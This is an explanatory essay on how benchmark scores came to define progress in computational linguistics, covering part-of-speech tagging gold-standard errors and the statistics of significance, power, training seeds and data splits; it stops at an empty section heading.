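# Benchmark scores in computational linguistics, and how to check what a model measures

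## How did benchmark scores come to define progress in computational linguistics?

Computational linguistics is the study of human language by computational means. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, described two motives for this work in *What is Computational Linguistics?* (2005). Some researchers want a computational explanation of a fact about language or how people process it. Others want a working component for a product such as a speech recogniser or search engine. The name natural language processing (NLP) tends to refer to the engineering work, but the distinction is loose. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, lists both as names for a single field.

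Researchers in computational linguistics usually argue for a new idea by reporting a score. They run a system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and compare the result with scores that other groups have published. The best published score is called the state of the art (SOTA). This practice is newer than the field itself. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that papers with an evaluation section were unusual in the early 1990s, but a decade later most papers had one.

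### How a benchmark works

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. The benchmark's makers collect several thousand reviews and ask people to label each one "positive" or "negative". These labels are the gold standard. The makers then split the reviews into a training set, a development set and a test set. Developers use the training set to fit their system, which predicts a label for each review and has its internal numbers adjusted to bring its predictions closer to the gold labels. They use the development set to try out different versions and settings as often as they like. They don't use the test set until the end, because a system already exposed to those reviews could give the right answers from memory.

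Suppose one test item is the sentence "I loved this movie", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. The system receives the sentence without its label and computes, say, a probability of 0.93 that the review is positive. Because that is above one half, it outputs "positive". The scoring program compares this output with the gold label and records a 1 because they match; it would record a 0 if they didn't. If the test set holds 1,000 reviews and the system gets 870 right, its accuracy is 87 percent. The developers report that figure in their paper and, if the benchmark has a leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by score), submit it there.

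Accuracy is the simplest metric, the metric being the rule that turns outputs into a score. It works badly when one of the answers is rare. Imagine 1,000 emails of which 100 are spam. A filter that lets everything through is right 900 times, which gives it 90 percent accuracy, and it is useless. Now imagine a filter that flags 80 emails, 60 of which really are spam. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that are spam, is 60/80, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of the spam that it caught, is 60/100, or 60 percent. Write TP for true positives (spam that the filter flagged), FP for false positives (good mail that it flagged) and FN for false negatives (spam that it missed). Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, a university course, gives the standard definitions:

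Precision: P = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall: R = TP / (TP + FN)

F-measure: F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F-measure, or F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for this filter it is 67 percent. Researchers prefer it to an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A filter that flags all 1,000 emails has perfect recall and 10 percent precision. The ordinary average of those is 55 percent, but F1 is only 18 percent. Using one number is also practical because, as Church and Hestness point out, systems can trade precision against recall in uninteresting ways, and a single score makes them easy to rank.

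Many tasks have no single right answer, so their gold standards need more thought. Church and Hestness describe a picture-labelling test in which the gold standard allows one label for each marked region. A system might reasonably call a certain region "hat", "cap", "green hat" or "baseball cap", but only one of these counts as correct. The problem is worse in translation, because any sentence has many good translations. The usual compromise is to have people translate the test sentences in advance and then count how many words or word-parts the machine's version shares with theirs. BLEU, the best-known metric of this kind, can use several human translations of each sentence. Jurafsky and Martin call such measures proxy metrics, and concede that an excellent translation could share nothing with the human version. Developers accept this limitation because a computer can calculate the score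 in moments, every time they change the system.

### Demonstrations, and the report that discredited them

The history also starts with translation. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English, with results such as "The quality of crude oil is determined by calory content." The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency then funded about a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the three agencies on whether to keep funding the work.

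ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody was about to. In a reading test it cited on physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension level was 29 percent lower. The report also printed recent samples from four systems, one of which had rendered a list of laboratory animals as "dogs, meeth, rats, sea SVINKI" (the last should have been guinea pigs). It then reprinted sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read than anything the newer systems had produced.

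Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this last comparison was unfair. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences chosen for the purpose, whereas the four later systems had to work on unprepared text, and two of them were still prototypes. That seems right if the question is whether the research had gone backwards. But Hutchins's explanation also supports the committee's complaint that the early results had been "deceptively encouraging". An audience in 1954 saw good English and could not tell how much of it depended on the choice of sentences.

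Research continued after the ALPAC report, which is usually said to have ended it. Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial US funding for some twenty years, but adds that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and that the Georgetown project had received no money since 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science* soon after the report's publication, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. The committee wanted the study of language by computer to continue. Pierce wrote a separate statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, and warned that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The committee's list of recommended research began with work on practical methods for evaluating translations.

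### Shared tests

It took about twenty years for anything like that to become normal. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, and the senior ones gave similar accounts of the years before benchmarks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave money to a few institutions without asking for deliverables. Researchers showed their work in small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by eye. The community was small enough that people knew one another and knew whose results to trust.

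Church and Hestness remember the same period less fondly. They write that reviewers rated papers from their own school of thought highly and papers from rival schools poorly. Researchers promised more in each grant proposal than in the last, and at the end of each round they declared the old problems solved. Before Church published an early paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) in 1988, colleagues advised against the topic because they considered tagging, and everything else in syntax, solved. Church and Hestness now say that researchers in those years overestimated how well their systems worked.

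These are recollections, some of them forty years old, from people who have sides in the argument, but they agree on how results were judged. Two groups working on the same problem would each choose their own examples and their own definition of success, so nobody could compare their claims, and an outsider could hardly check them.

In the mid-1980s, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding for speech and language research on the condition that projects submit to evaluation. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes this arrangement, known as the common task. The organisers set a formal metric, provide shared training data, and hold an open competition to compare approaches. Since every entrant has the same data and scoring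 rule, nobody can win by picking favourable examples. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had already been running their systems on shared collections of documents and queries since the 1960s.

Common tasks need common data, which was scarce and hard to share. The Linguistic Data Consortium began work in 1992 to address this shortage, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*. The Penn Treebank followed a year later. It was a collection of English text, much of it from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which annotators had marked the grammatical structure of every sentence as a tree. Researchers who built parsers, programs that work out such structures automatically, settled on a fixed division of the *Journal* text: sections 2 to 21 for training, section 22 for development, and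 section 23 for the final test. They scored a parser by the precision and recall of the phrases it marked. Someone interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said of the first results on the Treebank that "the climb started".

*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) places the change in the middle of a severe shortage of funding for artificial intelligence, from 1987 to 1993. The timing helped because text in electronic form was becoming plentiful, and a group that chose a modest task and reported a reliable number on it had something to offer cautious funders. The demand for numbers then grew stricter. According to one interviewee in the study by Gururaja and colleagues, DARPA wanted to see metrics every year under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001. The interviewees disagreed about whether this was good for research, and it is still disputed whether shared tests caused the field's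 later advances.

### From single tasks to overall rankings

For most of this period a benchmark tested one task, and a system built for that task might be useless for any other. This changed around 2018 with models such as BERT, which developers trained once on a large amount of text and then adapted to many tasks with a little further training. Each model now had a separate score for each task. Church and Hestness compare readers of these scores to people buying computer hardware in the 1990s, who faced more speed figures than anyone could take in. The computer industry addressed that problem with SPEC, a suite of varied programs whose results each manufacturer combined into one number.

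NLP adopted a similar remedy. In 2018 Alex Wang, Samuel Bowman and colleagues released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of nine English tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its leaderboard ranked systems by their average score. Within about a year the best systems had passed the human scores collected for comparison, and in 2019 much the same group released SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks. Systems passed its human baseline early in 2021. By contrast, one researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described part-of-speech tagging as a hill that took about twenty years to climb.

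Tests have moved further in the same direction because today's large language models generate text and can attempt almost any task that a user describes in words. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law. In 2026, broad indexes combine results from several benchmarks into a single number for each model.

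Preference rankings don't use a gold standard. A judge reads two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. The judge may be a person or, increasingly, another language model. The organisers can turn these choices into a ranking by treating each comparison as a game and computing ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons. Such a ranking records which answers the judges liked, and it suits open-ended conversation, where no answer key could exist.

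An index or a preference ranking is still a shared test in DARPA's sense, and it still serves the original purpose: if two groups both claim the better system, anyone can look up which one scores higher. But agreement on the data and the metric does not settle what the score means. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates evaluation that reports performance on a test from evaluation that tries to establish a capability, the underlying property of a system that explains its results. In Burden's example, a program that solves 80 percent of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50 percent, but if the mazes were trivially easy then neither is much good, and the percentages alone don't show how hard the mazes were. Two programs that both solve 99 percent may differ a great deal on harder mazes.

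On the 1,000 film reviews, a system with 87 percent accuracy beats one with 82 percent. Here too, anyone who wants to conclude that the better system recognises opinions, or that it will cope with hotel reviews or letters from 1850, needs further evidence that the test measures what its name suggests. Psychologists call this property construct validity. The field had become very good at finding out which system scored higher by 2015, when Christopher Manning, then president of the ACL, complained of an "over-focus on numbers".

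## What did Manning object to, and what did he want instead?

Manning's complaint takes up three sentences of his seven-page essay *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), which covers part of his presidential address to the ACL. The essay mainly answers a prediction that his field was about to become unnecessary, and the complaint is easier to understand as part of that answer.

### A field under threat

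The prediction was about deep learning, a way of training neural networks with many layers. A researcher chooses the network's layout and a measure of its errors, and training adjusts the network to reduce those errors, without anyone having to tell it what a noun is. By 2015 this method had sharply cut error rates in speech recognition and object recognition in pictures, and leading deep-learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton were naming language as the next target. At a workshop that year, Neil Lawrence compared NLP to "a rabbit in the headlights" that deep learning was about to flatten.

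Manning gave two reasons for calm. The first was that it had to be good for the field if influential people in machine learning wanted to work on language. The second, more important reason was that computational linguistics is "the domain science of language technology", so its central problems are about language and will remain whichever learning method is in fashion. He quoted a blog post by Joseph Reisinger, who had grown tired of start-ups offering "generic machine learning" and thought the work was closer to design than to coding. Manning saw the people who know about language as the designers.

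Manning wrote that recent ACL conferences had shown an "over-focus on numbers, on beating the state of the art". He called this "playing the Kaggle game", after a website where entrants compete for the best score on a data set. He wanted the field to put more effort into problems, approaches and architectures (the layouts of models). The comparison suits his argument because Kaggle entrants are given the problem, the data and the metric, and domain knowledge matters most in choosing those.

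Manning objected to the "rut" of adding word vectors to an existing system to gain a couple of percent. (A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar lists.) He didn't object to scores as such. He admired a new Google voicemail system that made 49 percent fewer transcription errors, and asked whether everyone in the field didn't dream of halving an error rate like that. He also suspected that deep learning's most dramatic gains might stay limited to signals such as sound and images, but large language models have since made dramatic gains in text.

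### What he wanted people to work on

His first example of better work was Universal Dependencies, a project he was spending much of his own time on. A dependency analysis links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "she is eating dinner", "she" depends on "eating" as its subject and "dinner" depends on it as its object. The project aimed to create one set of relations, word classes and grammatical features that people could use for every human language without distorting any of them too badly. Instead of trying to beat a score, contributors had to decide whether a label that works for English also works for Arabic, which takes knowledge of both languages.

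The second example is English words ending in "-ing", which can be verbs (like "eating" in the sentence about dinner), nouns ("the opening of the store"), prepositions ("concerning your point") or adjectives ("an unassuming man"). Manning pointed out that some of these words behave like nouns and verbs at once, so the sentence they appear in doesn't always settle which class is right. A standard test for a noun is that it can follow a word like "the", and a standard test for a verb is that it can take a direct object. In *Emma*, Jane Austen wrote of "the collecting and transcribing all the riddles", where "collecting" and "transcribing" pass both tests.

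Acceptability also comes in degrees. "Tom's winning the election was a big upset" sounds fine, "This teasing John all the time has got to stop" sounds slightly off, and "The cessation hostilities was unexpected" is plainly wrong. Manning cited Ann Houston's 1985 thesis on when English speakers say "-in'" instead of "-ing". She could predict their choice better by placing the words on a continuum from noun to verb than by sorting them into separate classes.

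Manning thought neural networks were promising for this kind of question because they represent things by degrees. He recalled that Whitney Tabor had used a small network in 1994 to model how "kind of" changed from part of a noun phrase ("that kind of knife") into a hedge ("we are kind of hungry"), probably by way of phrases that allow either reading, such as "a kind of dense rock". He also praised recent work that used word vectors to trace changes in meaning. He ended by asking his colleagues to think about problems, architectures, cognitive science, and how people learn, process and change language, instead of "just chasing state-of-the-art numbers".

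Manning gives evidence that the boundary between noun and verb is blurred, but none that ACL conferences had become too concerned with numbers. He doesn't count papers or cite a higher score from which nobody learned anything. His impression deserves some weight because he was president of the association, but readers can't check it. He also recommends subjects to study without explaining how to tell whether a score reflects knowledge of language.

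### A linguist's reaction

Norbert Hornstein, a linguist in Noam Chomsky's tradition, seldom agreed with Manning, and titled his 2015 blog post about the essay *Never thought I would say this*. He too expected general-purpose learning to fail on language without knowledge of how language is structured, and he thought linguists could usefully contribute to projects like Universal Dependencies. But he insisted that this work would be engineering. A set of labels that is convenient across many languages need not explain how the human capacity for language works, which is what his own branch of linguistics studies.

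Hornstein rejected the argument about "-ing" words. He thought Manning had confused "squishy data" with squishy categories: people's judgements may be graded even if the grammar has sharp categories. His logic is right. A sentence can sound slightly off because it is rare or hard to process, and its oddness is then not evidence about its grammar. But Hornstein left it to his readers to find an analysis with sharp categories that would produce Manning's examples, and he didn't mention Houston's result, which such an analysis would also have to explain.

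Whoever is right about the grammar, a benchmark needs a gold standard, so an annotator has to choose a label for "collecting". Manning had already studied what happens when annotators have to make such choices in a 2011 study of part-of-speech tagging, which contains much of the evidence missing from the essay.

### From 97 to 100 percent

The usual English benchmark for part-of-speech taggers consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe how they made its gold standard. They used 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. A program tagged the text first, and annotators then corrected its output, at more than 3,000 words an hour once they had some practice. One sample sentence begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers".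 An annotator corrected the program's tags for three of these nine words, "battle-tested", "buck" and "up". The program had tagged "up" as a preposition, and the annotator changed it to a particle, a small word that forms a unit with its verb.

By 2011 the best taggers agreed with this gold standard on about 97.3 percent of tokens (words and punctuation marks). This way of counting is generous. ACL's *POS Tagging (State of the art)*, a public table of results, explains that the figure includes punctuation and words that can only have one tag. A program that ignores context and gives every word its most common tag typically gets 85 to 90 percent. Manning therefore also reported how often his tagger matched the gold standard on every token in a sentence, which was about 56 percent of the time.

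The two figures are connected. Manning's development data held 131,768 tokens in 5,527 sentences, or about 23.8 tokens per sentence. Suppose each tag has a 97.3 percent chance of being right, whatever happens to its neighbours. The chance of getting every tag right in a sentence of average length is then

0.973^23.8 ≈ 0.52

The real figure is four points higher. Errors may cluster in certain sentences, but differences in sentence length could also explain the gap. For example, a sentence of 10 tokens and another of 38 have an average length of 24. If errors are independent, the chances of getting every token right are 76 percent for the first and 35 percent for the second, which average 56 percent.

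Manning wanted to know what it would take to raise tagging accuracy from 97 to 100 percent, so he sampled 100 errors and sorted them by cause. He counted any token where the tagger and the gold standard differed as an error.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| The gold standard was wrong | 15.5% |
| The gold standard was inconsistent, or the guidelines set no rule | 28% |
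| The word had no clear right answer | 12% |
| The tagger failed | 44.5% |

The tagger's own errors included words it had seen in training, but never with the tag they needed in the test sentence, and words whose tag depended on context too far away for it to use. The other 55.5 percent of errors are hard to attribute to the tagger. If the sample is typical, the tagger was clearly at fault on about 1.2 percent of all tokens, less than half the reported 2.7 percent error rate.

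Because the sample had only 100 disagreements, the true share not caused by tagger errors could be anywhere from about 46 to 65 percent. Manning had also helped to build the tagger, and he sorted the disagreements himself. This sample alone would be weak support for his conclusion, but other researchers had found the same faults in the treebank by quite different methods.

### Mistakes in the gold standard

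In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging*, Ratnaparkhi (1996) came across the problem while trying to improve a tagger. It did badly on certain common words, such as "about", which can be a preposition ("stories about developers") or an adverb ("about 40 people"). He gave the tagger extra clues for 29 of these words, but its accuracy on the development set rose only from 96.43 to 96.49 percent. He then plotted the gold tags for "about" against the order of the articles. The proportion of prepositions to adverbs jumped exactly where one annotator had taken over from another.

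So Ratnaparkhi trained and tested the tagger again, using only articles that a single annotator had tagged. Accuracy rose by 0.61 points to 97.04 percent, although the tagger had about 40 percent less text to learn from. The test articles were different too, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gain is large for this benchmark. In the ACL's table, the best-known tagger of 2003 scores 97.24 percent and the top entry, from 2018, scores 97.85, which is also a difference of 0.61 points.

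Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, used a program to search the *Journal* articles for passages that were repeated word for word but had some word tagged inconsistently. One sentence about the newspaper's "centennial year" appears 14 times, and annotators had tagged "centennial" as a noun in ten copies and as an adjective in four. Among passages of at least six words, the program found 2,495 such cases. Dickinson and Meurers checked them by hand, judged that 2,436 contained real errors, and corrected 4,417 tags as a result.

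Those corrections affect only about a third of one percent of the corpus, but the method finds a mistake only where the surrounding words recur. *CLiFF Notes*, a research report from the treebank makers' laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a higher estimated error rate of about 3 percent for the tagged material, slightly more than the disagreement between Manning's tagger and the gold standard. Padró and Màrquez (1998) argue in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers* that such noise can add more uncertainty to a score than the reported improvement of one tagger over another, in which case the comparison doesn't show which tagger is better.

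Manning made a start on correcting the treebank. He thought that better learning algorithms had little left to offer on this benchmark, and that giving taggers extra unlabelled text wouldn't help much either. He saw the best chance of progress in describing English better, with clearer categories and more consistent tags, and he presented his corrections as a first demonstration. But he also saw a limit to this approach, because some words may not belong to any one of a small number of classes. A project can adopt a convention for them, such as "always call this a noun", and its annotators will then agree more often. This makes the tags more reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree more closely. The convention still has no strong basis in the language, so nobody learns anything about "-ing" words from the higher agreement.

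Marcus and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They didn't want to force annotators into arbitrary decisions, so they allowed double tags, including "noun or gerund" and "adjective or gerund" for the sort of word that interested Manning.

### Learning the annotators' habits

The name "Salomon Brothers" shows how a score can rise for reasons unrelated to English. Dickinson and Meurers found that annotators had tagged "Brothers" in this name as a singular proper noun 42 times and as a plural one 30 times, and the tagging guidelines didn't settle which was right. A tagger that always chooses the singular matches the annotators' tag in 58 percent of these cases, and one that always chooses the plural matches it in 42 percent. The first tagger analyzes grammar no better than the second, but it scores higher because the annotators chose the singular more often.

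A tagger trained on one part of the treebank and tested on another has many opportunities to do this, because largely the same people, with the same habits, produced both. Nobody can tell from the score how much of it comes from these habits, but there are two useful clues.

One point of comparison for a tagger's accuracy is how often people agree with each other. When Marcus and colleagues tested this, annotators who tagged text from scratch agreed on 92.8 percent of tags. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, repeated the test with students who had months of training and experience. For each of 300 sentences from the treebank, two students worked independently and two others checked their work. The final versions agreed on 95.65 percent of tags. By then, automatic taggers had matched the treebank on more than 97 percent of tags for over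 a decade.

Taggers had not necessarily overtaken linguists. Two people who each get 97.8 percent of tags right, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on only about 95.7 percent, because a mistake by either one usually makes them disagree. Both students may therefore have been more accurate than the taggers. The treebank's tags also came from fallible people. If a program matches those people more closely than two trained annotators match each other, it may well have learned some of their conventions along with the grammar.

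The other clue is that someone who corrects a program's output tends to leave its choices alone, even where they would have chosen differently if they had started from scratch. To measure this, Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and made three gold standards for them. For one, a person tagged each sentence and a second person corrected the result. For the other two, people corrected the output of two different taggers. The taggers scored 95.3 and 95.6 percent against the human version, but 97.6 and 97.8 percent against corrected versions of their own output, which cut their measured errors by about half. Each tagger also scored higher against the other tagger's corrected output than against the human version.

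The corrected versions might have been better, since Marcus and colleagues had concluded from their own experiment that correcting a program's tags gives more accurate results than tagging from scratch. To check, Berzak and colleagues asked further annotators to choose between the versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the tags people had made from scratch in 64 percent of the disagreements with one corrected version and 57 percent with the other, though the second result could be chance. The way people made the gold standard therefore changed a tagger's score by about two points, more than the 1.4 points between the lowest and highest scores in the ACL's table. The Penn Treebank is itself a corrected version of a program's output. Later taggers differ from that program, but they may still have benefited if they behave like the rival taggers in this experiment.

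Taggers also make real errors. For *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers*, Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova (2024) collected example sentences from the online dictionary Wiktionary, removed every case they considered ambiguous, and kept 2,227 sentences on which at least one of four older taggers had failed. A newer neural tagger, not used in the selection, scored 97.2 percent on samples from the Penn Treebank and 86.8 percent on these sentences. It tagged "lit" as a noun in "He walked down the lit corridor", but tagged the sentence correctly when "dark" replaced "lit". The sentences were chosen to be difficult, so 86.8 percent is a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday text. But ambiguity can't explain these mistakes, and correcting the treebank's labels alone would not have fixed them.

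### Tagging in 2026

The ACL's table stops in 2018, but researchers still tag texts and compare scores. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on 15 English letters from 1690 to 1784, with spellings such as "grat destress". Annotators had labelled the texts with 139 different tags. The best language model matched about 97 percent of the labels, against 94.3 percent for CLAWS, an established tagging program. The gap was widest on a letter by a poor woman, where the best model scored 96.3 percent and CLAWS 77.4. An average that counts rare tags as heavily as common ones was lower, at about 87 percent.

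Other languages are further behind. In *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026), a study of medieval Romance languages, language models with extra training on each data set average about 85 percent. *LAMB* (2026) warns that most models' tagging scores for Latin are within a few points of one another, so training settings or chance could decide their order. Some of the Latin data follows the Universal Dependencies scheme, which was Manning's example of work that wasn't about scores and is now used for benchmarks too.

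Results from newer models are further evidence that tagging scores depend heavily on local conventions. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often a model labels every grammatical feature of an Arabic word as a treebank does. Google's Gemini 3 managed 48.8 percent with instructions alone and 86.6 percent after seeing ten examples. Ten examples are too few to teach it Arabic, but they probably showed it how the treebank's annotators label words. A program trained on the treebank, which had seen far more of the annotators' decisions, reached 96.3 percent. Tichý and colleagues also found, with the English letters, that annotators' past decisions were a better guide to their labels than their written rules. They gave models either the full tagging manual or a set of letters that annotators had already tagged. Overall accuracy was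 about the same, but the average that gives rare tags equal weight was about 10 percent higher with the tagged letters.

The same difficulty appears when models choose between the dictionary senses of a word. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the leading systems score within a point of one another, at 94 to 95 percent. On the difficult items that three lexicographers reviewed, the lexicographers share the remaining disagreements.

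Tichý and colleagues recommend reading accuracy as agreement with the annotators, and another of their tests shows why. Models had to sort 318 "-ing" clauses from newspaper reports into three grammatical types. The best run differed from the gold standard on six clauses. When the researchers rechecked the gold standard, they found two wrong labels and 15 debatable ones, so a model could match all 318 labels only by repeating the annotators' two mistakes.

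## When is a higher score a real improvement?

The gains that Manning complained about were a couple of percent, and a gain of that size can fail to be a real improvement in two ways. The new system may have scored higher by chance, in which case a second comparison might put the old one ahead. Or it may reliably score higher, but on a metric that doesn't reward better work. Statistical tests can detect the first problem but not the second.

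### Chance in the test items

The items in a test set are a sample. Whoever collected 500 film reviews could have collected a different 500, and every system's accuracy would have come out a little different. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a system with accuracy p on n items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system gets 80 percent of 500 reviews right, its score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The usual error bar, or 95 percent confidence interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. About 95 in 100 error bars built this way should contain the accuracy the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar reviews.

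Call that system A, and suppose that system B gets 82 percent of the same reviews right. The useful evidence is in the reviews where they disagree. Say that B alone is right on 40 and A alone on 30. On the other 430 they are both right or both wrong, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. If the systems were equally good, each of the 70 disagreements would be like the toss of a coin, and B should win about 35 of them, give or take 4. It won 40. McNemar's test turns this into a single number:

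z = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) = 10 / √70 ≈ 1.2

The matching p-value is about 0.23. If the two systems were equally good, about 23 percent of such tests would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, so B's lead is not significant. With ten times as many reviews in the same proportions, B would win 400 disagreements to 300. The gain would still be 2 points, but z would be 3.8 and p about 0.0002.

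Comparing the systems item by item is worthwhile because it reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points, the figure calculated from the two accuracies alone, to 1.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide for people who test language models, calls this reduction "free". The error falls because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Tests that are too small

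A p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that A and B are equally good, either. Suppose B really is 2 points better and the systems disagree on 14 percent of reviews, as above. A test with 500 reviews would then give a significant result only about 22 percent of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and usually ask for at least 80 percent. Reaching 80 percent here would take about 2,700 reviews.

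Low power also makes the results that do reach significance overstate the gain. With 70 disagreements, B has to win at least 44 to 26 to reach significance, a gain of 3.6 points. A team that got this result by luck and published it would report nearly double the true gain.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how large a gain over the best system of the day each accuracy task in the GLUE suite could detect with 80 percent power. They then compared it with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new state of the art. Five of the tasks show the range:

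| GLUE task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns (WNLI) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

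Unlike the two large tests, the three small ones could not reliably detect the gains claimed on them. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that about half of the claimed improvements would have passed one. This estimate is rough because they had to guess how often the systems' answers differed, using a formula fitted to other systems. They advised enlarging or retiring the film-review and paraphrase tests.

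### Chance in training

A neural network starts training from random internal numbers and processes the training examples in a random order. A program generates this randomness from a starting value called the seed, and a different seed produces a somewhat different network. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) examined how the seed affects a published ranking of two systems that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had reported a significant improvement over the system of Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych reran Ma and Hovy's system 86 times and Lample and colleagues' system 41 times, changing only the seed.

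| System | Published F1 | Lowest rerun | Median rerun | Highest rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The medians reverse the published order. None of the 86 reruns reached Ma and Hovy's published score, so something besides the seed may also have differed. The best and worst runs of their system differed significantly, even though both used the same design and training data. McNemar's test and similar tests would not have revealed the problem, because they compare two particular trained networks, while the papers made claims about two designs.

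Keeping the run that does best on the development set doesn't always avoid bad luck. For the system of Lample and colleagues, the run with the best development score got 90.31 on the test set, while the runner-up got 91.00. Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 other networks twice each, across five tasks. On the name-finding task, the typical gap between two runs of the same network was 0.38 points, more than the 0.27 points between the published scores. The largest gap on any task was 8.23 points.

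Unequal effort makes this worse. The reruns of Ma and Hovy's system had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If such scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 0.45 points above the mean. A team that compares its best of 20 runs with a rival's single run can therefore expect to win even if the systems are identical. Companies that enter several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score get the same advantage. Most teams also adjust settings such as the size of the network, and they tend to spend longer doing this for their own system than for its rivals. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned several designs equally thoroughly and found that an older standard design performed better than newer ones that were thought to have surpassed it.

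### Chance in the split

Researchers had tested taggers on the same few sections of the *Wall Street Journal* for almost two decades, so some taggers might have become better suited to those sections than to other text. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine English taggers, each presented as state of the art when it came out, and got six to run. On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was significant. They then repeated the comparison on twenty random splits of the same corpus into training, development and test sets.

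On the standard split, Manning's 2011 tagger had beaten LAPOS, a tagger from the same year, by 97.35 to 97.22 percent. It was significantly better in only one of the twenty random splits, and it scored lower in two. Gorman and Bedrick repeated the comparison on OntoNotes, a collection in which one experienced annotator had tagged much of the same text again. Manning's tagger was never significantly better than LAPOS there, and it scored lower in fourteen of the twenty splits. Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter significance threshold than usual because they were running so many tests, but that can't explain why the tagger scored lower.

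Each of the other four gains from one tagger to the next was significant in at least nineteen of the twenty splits of the Penn Treebank, although one was significant in only seven splits of OntoNotes. Accuracy rose by 1.28 points from the oldest tagger to the newest. Most of these small gains were therefore real, in the limited sense that they would recur on similar newspaper articles.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argue that random splits are too easy. Random splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test data, so a system is tested on names and topics it has already seen. On all seven tasks they tried, systems did worse on newly sampled text than random splits had predicted. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a model made about 80 percent fewer errors than random guessing on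 a random split, but only 45 percent fewer on sentences from other books. Those books came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly old books, so one could object that the task had changed.

Their tagging result is harder to dismiss. When they removed one component from a neural tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on reports from a different news agency. These figures are again shares of a guesser's errors that the tagger avoided. A researcher who relied on random splits would have published the component as an improvement, even though users with slightly different news would have been better off without it.

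### Error bars for language models

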